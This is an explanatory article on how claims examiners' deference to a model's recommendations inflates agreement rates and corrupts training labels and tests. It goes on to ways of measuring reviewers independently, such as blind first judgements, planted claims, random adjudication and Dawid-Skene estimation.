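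Wikipedia's editors could appeal to the people who decided what the bot was allowed to do. Developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to contest its decisions. According to Hill, this lowered error rates over time. The editors could also debate the bot in public before it was approved, and its operators had to answer them. Call-centre staff often lack these advantages. In many of the British workplaces, employers consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

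### Letting the auditor choose which claims to reopen

An insurer can get much of the benefit of an audit without treating the auditor as right. It could have a senior examiner reopen the claims on which the examiner and the auditor disagree, and count only the errors that the senior examiner confirms. Suppose the examiner accepts half of the recommendations unread, so that 75 of her 1,000 decisions are wrong. If the senior examiner's own decisions are always correct, the results are:

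| Claims reopened | Number | Wrong decisions found (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 110 | 8 |
| Only the examiner's overrides | 70 | 22.5 |
| Disagreements with an auditor that repeats 60% of the first model's errors | 110 | 42.5 |
| Disagreements with an independent auditor | 160 | 67.5 |

Even the auditor with correlated errors finds nearly twice as many lapses as an audit of overrides, and about five times as many as a random sample of the same size, because it checks every claim, including those where the examiner agreed with the first model. It also applies one rule to every examiner, whereas two supervisors might choose different claims to reopen.

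However, the examiner was right on most of the claims that the senior examiner reopened, whichever auditor was used. If the insurer docked the examiner's pay for every disagreement, it would mostly penalise good decisions. The senior examiner should also see the two answers without knowing which came from a model, since people may defer to the model.

The auditor that repeats 60% of the first model's errors misses 32.5 wrong decisions, nearly all on claims that both models got wrong. The senior examiner could find these only by also reopening some claims on which everyone agreed.

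Before relying on an auditor, an insurer could run it on claims where adjudicators have already found the first model wrong. If the auditor repeats 60% of the first model's errors, a test on 100 such claims would usually estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. The claims should come from a random sample, because errors that examiners happened to catch may also be easier for another model to catch. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Such a set can also help correct a biased judge. When Li and colleagues used held-out examples to adjust a judge's scores, its bias towards a related model fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's prompt didn't reduce it.

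## Reviewed decisions as training labels

An insurer that wants to update its claims model needs past claims with answers. Adjudicated answers are scarce, but examiners decide every claim, and their decisions are already in the database. The insurer can use most of these decisions as training labels and hold some back to test the new model. But if the examiners mostly accepted the old model's recommendations, the insurer will train and test the new model largely on the old model's answers.

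### How a copied error becomes the correct answer

Suppose the examiner from the running example has a deference share of 0.9. The model is right on 90% of claims, and she would be right on 95%, but she accepts nine recommendations in ten without reading the file. Over 1,000 claims, the loop works like this:

1. The model makes 100 wrong recommendations.
2. The examiner accepts 90 of them unread. She reads the files for the other ten and corrects 9.5 on average, so 90.5 get through. She also adds 4.5 errors by overriding correct recommendations.
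3. The insurer stores all 1,000 decisions as correct answers. Of these labels, 95 are wrong, and 90.5 of the wrong ones repeat the model's errors.
4. The insurer trains the next model on some of these labels and tests models on the rest. The existing model matches 98.6% of the labels, although it is still right on only 90% of claims.
5. The manager takes 98.6% to be the model's accuracy, concludes that examiners rarely have a good reason to override it, and sets an agreement target of 99%. If the examiner meets the target by reading even fewer files, about 93 of the model's next 100 errors will enter the labels.

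If she judged every claim herself, the labels would be better and the model would look much worse:

| | She judges every claim | She accepts 90% unread |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 95% | 90.5% |
| Model errors stored as correct answers (of 100) | 5 | 90.5 |
| True accuracy of the existing model | 90% | 90% |
| Its score against the labels | 86% | 98.6% |
| Score of a perfect model against the labels | 95% | 90.5% |

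When the examiner judges every case herself, her labels lower the model's score because they expose 95 of its 100 errors, as a test should, and also wrongly count 45 of its correct answers as errors. When she copies nine in ten of the model's recommendations, those figures fall to 9.5 and 4.5, and the model's score rises. A manager who judged the labels by the model's score would therefore prefer the mostly copied ones.

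The last row of the table matters when the insurer chooses between models. Suppose a supplier offers a model that is right on every claim. It would score 90.5% against the copied labels, so the insurer would keep the existing model, which scores 98.6%. Against the independent labels, the supplier's model would score 95% and the existing model 86%.

### What the next model learns

Suppose all 100 of the model's errors are burst-pipe claims that it mistakes for slow leaks, and that it makes this mistake on every burst-pipe claim. Suppose also that the next model learns whichever answer is more common for each kind of claim. If the examiner judges everything herself, 95 of the 100 burst-pipe labels are "pay", so the next model learns to pay those claims. Her errors are scattered across all kinds of claims, where correct labels outnumber them, so the next model could become more accurate than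 she is.

At a deference share of 0.9, 90.5 of the burst-pipe labels are "deny" and only 9.5 are her corrections, so the next model learns to deny these claims too. With these figures, most of the burst-pipe labels are wrong once her deference share exceeds about 0.47.

There is some evidence that errors in reviewed labels follow patterns like this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier research which found that people's errors are more systematic when they correct suggested labels than when they label from scratch.

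A model might instead learn to reproduce the examiner's decisions exactly, including the corrections. The next model's accuracy would then equal that of her final decisions:

next m = dm + (1 − d)r

Starting from 90%, the model would reach 90.5% after one round and slowly approach 95%, as long as the reviewer's errors stayed independent of each new model's. Closing half the gap would take seven rounds. If she judged every claim, the model would reach 95% in one round.

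In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse this second case more generally. They assume that a firm trains each model on the decisions people made with the previous one, and that the new model learns to reproduce those decisions perfectly. If people improve on the models' recommendations, each new model is better than the last, until the models reach a level at which people no longer improve on them. If people make the recommendations worse, the models deteriorate in the same way. A firm that measures its models only against those decisions can't tell whether they are improving or deteriorating.

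Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the loop would probably have improved the model. They asked 1,408 people to fill a knapsack with items worth as much as possible in total, within a weight limit. Some participants saw a model's suggested solution. When the suggestions were worth about 72% of the best possible value, people's own solutions reached 89.4%. When the suggestions were worth 92%, people's solutions reached 92.6%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement on the suggestions. The researchers infer that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%.

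But the participants could compare the value of their solution with the model's on the screen, which an examiner can't do for a kitchen claim. The researchers also trained the models on optimal solutions, not participants' answers, so they didn't run the loop.

In the running example, copying makes the model's errors last longer but doesn't add to them. The model would get worse if the examiner's overrides did more harm than good. It could also become less accurate if new kinds of claims arrived and the labels still repeated answers that suited the old ones.

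### Simulations with intensive-care records

Much of the research on this loop in medicine goes back to *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which simulates a hospital model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death, doctors who trust it may give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital's records then contain a death that matches the prediction, and the next model is trained on it.

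The researchers simulated this with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the label to "died" with a set probability, which represented the doctors' trust in the model. They tried probabilities from 50% to 100%. Then they updated the model on the altered labels and repeated the process with the next batch of patients.

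The false positive rate, meaning the share of survivors whom the model wrongly expected to die, generally rose with repeated updates, but more slowly when trust was lower. The increase also depended on how many correct labels the model started with. In one set of runs, a model trained on 100 patients went from a false positive rate of 5% to 25.4% after 40 new patients. A model trained on 1,000 patients also started at 5% and was still at 5.1% after 440 new patients. When the starting rate was 20%, the model trained on 100 patients reached 45.6% after 30 new patients, and the one trained on 1,000 was at 19.2% after 20 new patients.

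The AUC, a common measure of model quality, did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. In one simulation, the AUC stayed about the same while the false positive rate climbed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order but predicted death for more of them.

Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false positive rate increased. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for another, whose false positive rate on the original training data fell as the researchers adjusted its threshold for predicting death. The simulated doctors therefore trusted that model more. An insurer could make the same mistake if it told its examiners to rely on the model according to its latest test score.

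*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), extends the simulations to data on income and credit risk. Most of its experiments assume the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. More complex neural networks deteriorated faster when the initial error rate was high, because they were better at learning the wrong labels. Frequent updates did much more damage when the researchers discarded old data than when they kept it.

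Some of the results are encouraging for human review. One model started with a false positive rate of 20%, but a random half of its false positives were corrected before they became labels. It held up much better than a model that started at 10% with no corrections, although both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first. Random corrections probably help because they supply counterexamples for many kinds of error. An examiner who reads a random tenth of her files provides some of these counterexamples, but if she always skips one kind of claim, the labels will contain no corrections for that kind.

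In the hospital simulations, a wrong prediction can change the label only by changing what happens to the patient. In the insurer's loop, the label is the examiner's decision, so a wrong recommendation becomes a wrong label as soon as she accepts it.

In the simulations, errors also spread in only one direction. Each false alarm trains the model to classify more patients as dying, which leads to more false alarms. The insurer's loop would work more like this if examiners caught wrong payments but copied wrong denials. Each new model might then deny more claims than the last.

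### What suggested labels do to people's answers

Adam and colleagues chose how much their simulated doctors trusted the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far real people's labels move towards a model's suggestions, and how this affects the model's test score. They recruited 410 people online to label the themes in excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism".

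Five people labelled each excerpt without help, and the researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five chose it. Other groups of five did the same with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

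The researchers then graded the same answers from each model against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people had made with its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

These annotators don't seem to have been rushing. They took at least as long with suggestions as without, and failed about as many comprehension questions about the task. They also reported more confidence in their answers. A manager checking for careless work would probably have found nothing unusual.

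The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The experiment doesn't show which labels were better. Themes are open to interpretation, and GPT-4 may have identified some that people missed. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts might follow suggestions less than the study's online annotators did.

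An older experiment used trained annotators and did compare the quality of the labels. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had five students mark the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. The students had trained for two months and then spent five months on similar work. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second checked the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. This gave the researchers three sets of labels on which to test the parsers:

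| Labels used for the test | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch and checked | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored almost equally well on the labels made from scratch, but each scored clearly higher than the other on labels corrected from its own output. An insurer that compared its current model with a competitor's on reviewed decisions would likewise favour the current one. Each parser also scored higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on those made from scratch, probably because the two shared some errors.

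The fifth student judged the disagreements between the sets without knowing where each answer came from. These judges preferred the labels made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference was much stronger, at 74% to 85%, when a student had approved one parser's answer and the other parser disagreed with it. When the two parsers agreed, the judges showed little or no preference for the labels made from scratch. A second model's disagreement can therefore help find bad copied labels.

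Having several people approve each label may not help if they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between annotators can then overstate the quality of their labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

In an experiment, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. If an insurer's examiners must justify every override in writing but not acceptances, the extra work may likewise leave more errors in its labels.

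Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied a later stage of the loop, in which an organisation grades people against labels from the same source that trained the model. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students check 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a model's help. The model had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. Its help raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

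The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. These readers considered 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the model's help and 80.8% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

This suggests, but doesn't show, that the original gain was false. The second test had fewer X-rays, so it was less likely to detect a real gain, and the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. The study does illustrate how someone who correctly notices a problem the model missed can lose a point if the labels contain the same error.

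### How this differs from selective labels and model collapse

With selective labels, as in the bail and loan examples, some cases have no answer. In the copying loop, every claim has an answer, but many of the answers come from the model.

Missing answers can create a feedback loop too. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users give feedback only on the items a system recommends to them. If a company adds this feedback to its training data, some items become even more over-represented, and adding it to the test data biases the test too. Adam and colleagues' first study describes a 2018 analysis of policing by Ensign and colleagues. If a police force sends officers wherever they have discovered more crime, a slight difference between two areas can eventually lead it to send everyone to one of them.

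The two problems have different remedies. An insurer that investigates only the claims its model flags for fraud would have to investigate a random sample of the others to learn what fraud it was missing. If its examiners copy the model's answers, it needs someone to judge some claims without seeing those answers. A kitchen claim may need both remedies. A second examiner can disagree with a denial, but the insurer will learn little from what happens afterwards unless it sends someone to inspect the pipe.

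In model collapse, a model learns from data that it or an earlier model generated, and over several generations it can lose the rarer features of the original data. An insurer would risk this if it trained a model on model-generated claims. In the copying loop, only the answers come from the model. Real policyholders still supply the claims, so unusual ones keep arriving.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested a narrow version of collapse. They trained a model on reviews of scientific papers submitted to a conference, had it write new reviews, and used these to train successor models. A successor that learned only from generated reviews gave 40.0% of papers the middling rating of 6, compared with 33.4% for a successor that learned from the conference's own reviews. It gave 11.2% the low rating of 3, compared with 20.1%. Its ratings also matched the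 conference's slightly less often (72.5% compared with 74.6%). A claims model could learn the wrong answer about burst pipes without its decisions becoming less varied, for example if it still denied the same share of claims as before.

Keeping old data can help with both problems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a model's test error can stay within limits if developers train on all their accumulated real and generated data, but that collapse can occur if generated data replaces the original. The insurer's most valuable old data would be the claims its examiners decided before it introduced any model.

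### What happens in deployed systems

Experiments with real people show that suggestions change labels and raise test scores. The evidence that models deteriorate over repeated rounds of retraining comes mainly from simulations. Nobody seems to have published a case in which an organisation went through the whole loop and then set a stricter agreement target because the score had improved.

However, researchers often build labels from a model's suggestions. Berzak and colleagues list German, French and Arabic collections of parsed sentences that researchers made by correcting the output of automatic tools. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for labelling eye damage from diabetes in which clinicians always start from an AI's suggestion. It acknowledges that clinicians may accept confident but wrong suggestions, and that researchers still need to study how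 often this happens.

The closest evidence on retraining comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and examined patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm. They used these estimates to model the effect of retraining, and found that each retraining would reduce the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses would add up.

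CHARTwatch's labels mislead in the opposite way from the insurer's. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this a model becoming a victim of its own success. The Toronto study is good evidence that using a model can spoil its future training data, but it doesn't show how often people copy a model's errors.

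House prices are an example of the more familiar direction. Adam and colleagues' second study cites a 2020 analysis by Malik of Zestimate, the tool that the property website Zillow uses to estimate home values. Malik found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after overestimating them. Presumably some buyers and sellers treated the estimate as a guide to the price.

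A loop of this kind can stop getting worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose decisions make the predicted outcome 20% more or less likely. The model starts out unbiased and drifts away from people's real preferences as it retrains. Its errors level off after about 10,000 steps, by which point it predicts the outcomes well because its decisions have helped to produce them.

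### What slows the loop

The insurer can have examiners decide some claims before they see the recommendation. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own. Adam and colleagues' second study recommends recording doctors' opinions before and immediately after they see a prediction, but only for a random share of patients, because doing this for everyone would disrupt the doctors' work too much.

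When blind labels are too expensive to use everywhere, they are most useful in the test set. For *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, radiologists used AI assistance to outline tumours in the scans of 14 training patients, but two experts outlined the tumours of the eight test patients from scratch. An insurer that did the same could still train a bad model on copied decisions, but it would have a much better chance of noticing. It should expect the existing model's score to fall from 98.6% to about 86% when it switches to blind labels, and tell the manager in advance that the drop doesn't mean the model has become worse.

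New outcome data can correct errors that examiners and the model share. The insurer might learn from a plumber's report that a pipe burst, or from a successful appeal that it should have paid. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses or following up with patients, and at a minimum training only on cases where confidence in the decision is high enough. An outcome helps less if the decision influenced it, as when a nursing-home patient leaves because the insurer has stopped paying.

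The insurer also needs to record how each label came about, because it may not be able to work this out later. In their second study, Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods for finding labels that the model's errors had corrupted. All three performed poorly, and on the credit data none did better than chance. Discarding every case in which the model had predicted death worked well in their simulations, but only because the errors were all in one direction and the old data still contained correctly labelled deaths. An insurer that discarded every claim its model had recommended denying would have few denials left to train on.

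Recording only whether the examiner accepted or overrode the recommendation isn't enough either. At a deference share of 0.9, she agrees with the model on 986 of 1,000 claims, but she judged only 86 of those herself and copied the other 900. If the insurer kept only her 14 overrides, every label would contradict the existing model, including on the 4.5 claims the model got right. If the insurer recorded which 100 claims she judged herself, it could train on labels that are 95% right, and the existing model would score 86% against them.

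## Measuring reviewers without using the model as the standard

To measure how well its examiner reviews the model's recommendations, an insurer needs correct answers for at least some of the claims she reviews, from a source other than the model. These answers cost money, so it helps to decide what to calculate from them before collecting them.

### Two rates instead of one

Since an agreement rate counts good and bad overrides alike, the insurer could instead report two figures for each examiner:

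- the share of the model's errors that she catches
- the share of the model's correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides

In the running example, the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and the examiner corrects 95 of them, so she catches 95% of its errors. She also overrides 45 of its 900 correct recommendations, or 5%. Other examiners with the same queue would look like this:

| Examiner | Agreement rate | Model errors caught | Correct recommendations wrongly overridden |
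|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file, right on 95% | 86% | 95% | 5% |
| Same ability, accepts half unread | 93% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Same ability, accepts nine in ten unread | 98.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Reads every file, shares the model's blind spots | 95% | 40% | 1.1% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin-tosser catches more errors than the examiner with blind spots, so the share of errors caught means little without the share of correct work wrongly flagged. Airport security has the same problem. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point out that a screener who flagged every bag would find every weapon but also stop every harmless passenger. Two equally able screeners can differ on both rates because one is more willing to flag a bag.

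An insurer would do better to report both rates than to merge them into one index of ability. Sterchi and colleagues tested two popular indices by having 31 professional screeners inspect images normally and also under an instruction to flag bags more readily. Both indices fell under that instruction, although a valid measure of ability should have stayed the same.

Whether her review helps also depends on how good the model is:

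change in accuracy = (1 − m) × share caught − m × share wrongly overridden

With m at 0.90, the examiner adds five percentage points to accuracy. Suppose the insurer then buys a model that is right on 99% of claims, and her two rates stay the same. Her review now lowers accuracy by four points, because the model leaves few errors for her to catch and she still overturns some correct recommendations. Her agreement rate rises from 86% to 94%.

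The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats high agreement as a possible warning sign. Its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and can't show that they have genuinely assessed them, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The guidance also says that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

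### A first judgement without the recommendation

The insurer can hide the model's recommendation until the examiner has recorded a decision, then show it and let her change her mind. It then has her unaided answer, the model's answer and her final answer on the same claim. Texas McCombs' *Picking the Right Doctor?*, a business school's article on research into grading experts, explains that it is hard to tell whether AI is improving a doctor's diagnoses without knowing how accurate the doctor was before.

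First judgements can reveal deference even before anyone establishes the correct answers. Suppose the insurer hides the recommendation on 200 of the examiner's claims, chosen at random, and she disagrees with the model on 14% of them. On her ordinary claims she overrides only 1.4%. If she judged all of those too, she would presumably override 14% of them, so she seems to be judging about a tenth:

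d = 1 − 1.4/14 = 0.9

With 200 hidden claims, the 14% could be off by about five points either way, which puts d between roughly 0.85 and 0.93. The calculation assumes that she picks the claims to skip at random. If she mostly skips routine claims where she would have agreed with the model anyway, the estimate will be too low. But deferring on those claims doesn't change any decisions, so the underestimate matters little to the insurer.

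A claim takes the reviewer longer when the model's recommendation is hidden, because she has to assess the claim from scratch. If the insurer hid the recommendation on every claim, it would have to pay for a full set of independent decisions, which may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but probably not for a broken window. The insurer also has to remove other clues to the recommendation, such as a summary written by the model.

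The main weakness is that a first judgement measures what the examiner can do when she has to read the file. An examiner who normally accepts nine in ten recommendations without reading the file could be right on 95% of the claims where the recommendation is hidden. An appraisal based only on those claims would rate her as highly as a colleague who reads every file.

### Planted claims with known answers

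The insurer can slip claims with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary queue to see what she does when a recommendation is on the screen. Airports do something similar with a system called threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they detect. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

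Companies that mark school tests plant answers too. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes a testing programme in 11 American states and territories. Experts had already scored 5% of the short written answers that raters scored, and the software mixed these in inconspicuously. Over one season, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to planted answers, or about 485 each. A second person also independently scored 15% of the answers, and supervisors used both sets of results to decide whose work to check. NCIEA argues that agreement between raters can't establish the amount or kind of inaccuracy, and lists planted answers among the remedies.

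Neither system plants a recommendation, so an insurer would have to adapt the method by attaching a recommendation to each planted claim, some of which must be wrong. Suppose the insurer plants 120 claims in a quarter, which is 5% of the roughly 2,400 that the examiner handles. If it picked them at random, the model would be wrong on only about 12, too few to measure reliably how well she catches errors. It should choose 60 on which the model was wrong and 60 on which it was right. An examiner who reads everything would catch about 57 of the 60 errors, and one who accepts nine recommendations in ten unread would catch about six. The 60 correct recommendations would show whether an examiner was catching errors simply by overriding a lot.

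The best wrong recommendations for testing examiners are real ones that adjudicators found in a random sample of earlier claims. Using only errors that examiners had caught would probably make the test too easy. An experienced examiner might find invented errors implausible and realise she was being tested.

Planted cases can look fake, a problem airports have run into. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images to contain a visible flaw or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but some of those hits may have come from noticing the fake rather than the weapon. Reviewers could likewise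 recognize a planted insurance claim by an old date or a policy number in the wrong format.

Planting many errors can also make the examiner more alert. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and airports plant images of threats partly to counteract this. In the insurer's test, the planted errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations she sees from 10% to about 12%, so the effect on her alertness should be small. If the model were right on 99% of claims, the same 60 errors would more than triple that share, and her score would be a less reliable guide to how she performs on an ordinary day.

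The choice of cases also affects examiners' scores. In the American tests, accuracy varied considerably between written answers but relatively little between raters. An examiner who happened to get the hard planted claims could look worse than an equally good colleague, so the insurer should give everyone the same planted claims or adjust for difficulty. Planted claims also have no policyholder to phone, so an examiner whose best corrections come from phone calls will do worse on this test than in her real work.

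### Later outcomes

Some decisions eventually produce evidence about whether they were right, and the hiring and bail studies judged overrides by such evidence. For an insurer, the evidence might be a plumber's report or the result of an appeal. It is often cheap to obtain because somebody already produces it for another reason. The examiner also can't tell in advance which claims will be tested.

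Besides arriving late, outcomes often reveal one kind of mistake more readily than the other. Walter describes this problem in medicine in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*. Doctors usually do a confirmatory procedure only on people with at least one positive test, so if every test misses a patient's illness, it doesn't enter the data.

Suppose an insurer discovers every wrong payment when a contractor starts the repair, but only one in ten wrong denials, because few policyholders contest them. One examiner wrongly pays 40 claims and wrongly denies 10, while a colleague wrongly pays 10 and wrongly denies 40. Both have made 50 mistakes, but the insurer will record 41 for the first examiner and 14 for the colleague, who will appear to have made about a third as many.

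The insurer can fix this by investigating a random sample of denied claims as thoroughly as it investigates paid ones. For a kitchen claim, it would send a plumber to some of the homes where it has refused to pay. A court can't do the equivalent for a defendant it has detained, so the bail researchers had to rely on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

An outcome may also fail to match what the reviewer was supposed to decide. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses child welfare data, calls this a construct gap. For example, a later report of abuse isn't the same as the risk a social worker had to assess at the time. The experts' past decisions can't simply replace the outcome, because the paper notes that experts are often wrong in difficult tasks like this one.

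### Adjudicating a random sample

The most direct method is to have adjudicators decide a random sample of the examiner's claims, including ones where she agreed with the model.

The examiner who accepts nine in ten recommendations unread agrees with the model on 986 of every 1,000 claims, and 90.5 of those decisions are wrong. If adjudicators drew 200 agreed claims at random from her quarter's work, they would find about 18 wrong decisions, or 9%, give or take four percentage points. An audit of her overrides would find none of these errors, because it would exclude the claims where she agreed with the model.

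The insurer can then estimate both of the rates it needs. It adjudicates all her overrides, which takes little time because she makes only 14 per 1,000 claims. About 9.5 of these correct the model. Based on the sample, she missed about 90 other errors per 1,000 claims, so she catches roughly one in ten. With sampling error, the true share is between about 7% and 16%, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 95%.

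The same sample would have shown a difference between the two offices that looked identical in the audit of overrides. Among 200 claims on which the examiner and the model agreed, there would be about 18 mistakes in Leeds, where examiners deferred heavily to a mediocre model, and probably none in Bristol, where careful examiners worked with an excellent one.

But finding no errors in a sample of 200 wouldn't prove that the Bristol examiners are careful. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 148 missed errors across Bristol's 9,860 agreed claims. The examiners are known to have caught 95 errors, so they could have caught as few as 39% of the total. When a model is rarely wrong, an insurer needs either a much larger sample or planted errors to find out whether its examiners are still checking.

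Adjudicators make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can make a good examiner look much worse. Suppose an adjudicator is wrong on 5% of claims at random, and grades the good examiner who catches 95 of 100 model errors. Among the 855 claims that she and the model both got right, the adjudicator will wrongly mark about 43 as errors. She will then appear to have missed about 48 model errors instead of five, and her measured catch rate will fall from 95% to 66%. If a second adjudicator independently rechecks the agreed claims marked as wrong, and the insurer counts only those that both mark as wrong, the rate recovers to about 93%. Because only claims marked as wrong are rechecked, this will also wrongly clear a few real errors, but far fewer than the false ones it removes.

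Adjudicators should see a mix of claims where the examiner agreed with the model and claims where she overrode it, without seeing the model's recommendation or her decision. Otherwise they may defer to the same answers she did, which would make her decisions look more accurate than they are.

At the examiner's usual pace, 200 claims take five working days, and careful adjudication takes longer. Checking 200 claims for each member of a team of ten would therefore take at least 50 working days a quarter. An insurer that couldn't spare that much time could draw one sample of 200 from the whole team to learn whether review is working, then sample individuals only if the result was bad. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances, and to log overrides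 and the reasons for them. The logged reasons could help an adjudicator understand claims where the reviewer overrode the model, but the log will have no entries for claims where the two agreed.

### Estimating accuracy without any correct answers

Statisticians have also found ways to estimate how often judges are wrong when nobody knows the right answer to any case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where clinicians may record the same fact differently. It needs several people to judge the same cases. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the manual for a software version, describes the two steps that the method alternates between. Applied to insurance claims, it would run as follows:

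1. Start with a provisional answer to each claim, such as the majority's.
2. Treat those answers as correct and estimate each judge's error rates, separately for claims that deserve payment and claims that deserve denial.
3. Use the error rates to work out how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" as a way of finding the best-fitting error rates. It isn't obvious why those should be anywhere near the truth, since the starting point is only a vote. The reason is that accurate judges leave a pattern in who agrees with whom. For yes/no claims and independent errors, the formula for the agreement rate can be rearranged as:

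2A − 1 = (2r − 1)(2m − 1)

With only the examiner and the model, this is one equation with two unknowns, which is why their agreement rate can't show how accurate either of them is. Now add a colleague who decides the same claims without seeing a recommendation and is right on 80% of them. The examiner agrees with the model on 86% of claims and with the colleague on 77%, and the model agrees with the colleague on 74%. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the examiner's accuracy follows:

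(2r − 1)² = (0.72 × 0.54) / 0.48 = 0.81, so r = 0.95

The insurer has recovered her true accuracy without adjudicating a single claim. (The equations would also fit if all three judges were wrong far more often than right, so it has to assume that they aren't.)

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two judges can be enough to estimate error rates if both judge two groups of cases, and the condition is more common in one group than in the other. Two judges answering yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. Since the shares of the four combinations must add up to 100%, each group supplies three independent figures, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: each judge's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of cases with the condition in each group.

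They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates were close, but the culture results came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so they weren't an independent check. An insurer could try the method on two queues of claims, one with many that deserve denial and one with few.

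Both methods assume that judges err independently given the truth. Among claims that deserve payment, one judge's error doesn't change the chance that another judge errs, and the same holds among claims that deserve denial. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists independence as one of the approach's main assumptions, along with each test being equally accurate in every group. An insurer's two queues might also violate the equal-accuracy assumption if one queue has harder claims.

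An examiner who has read the recommendation doesn't meet the independence condition, because some of her answers are the model's. If the insurer applies the three-judge calculation to her final decisions anyway, it gets these estimates, with the true figures in brackets:

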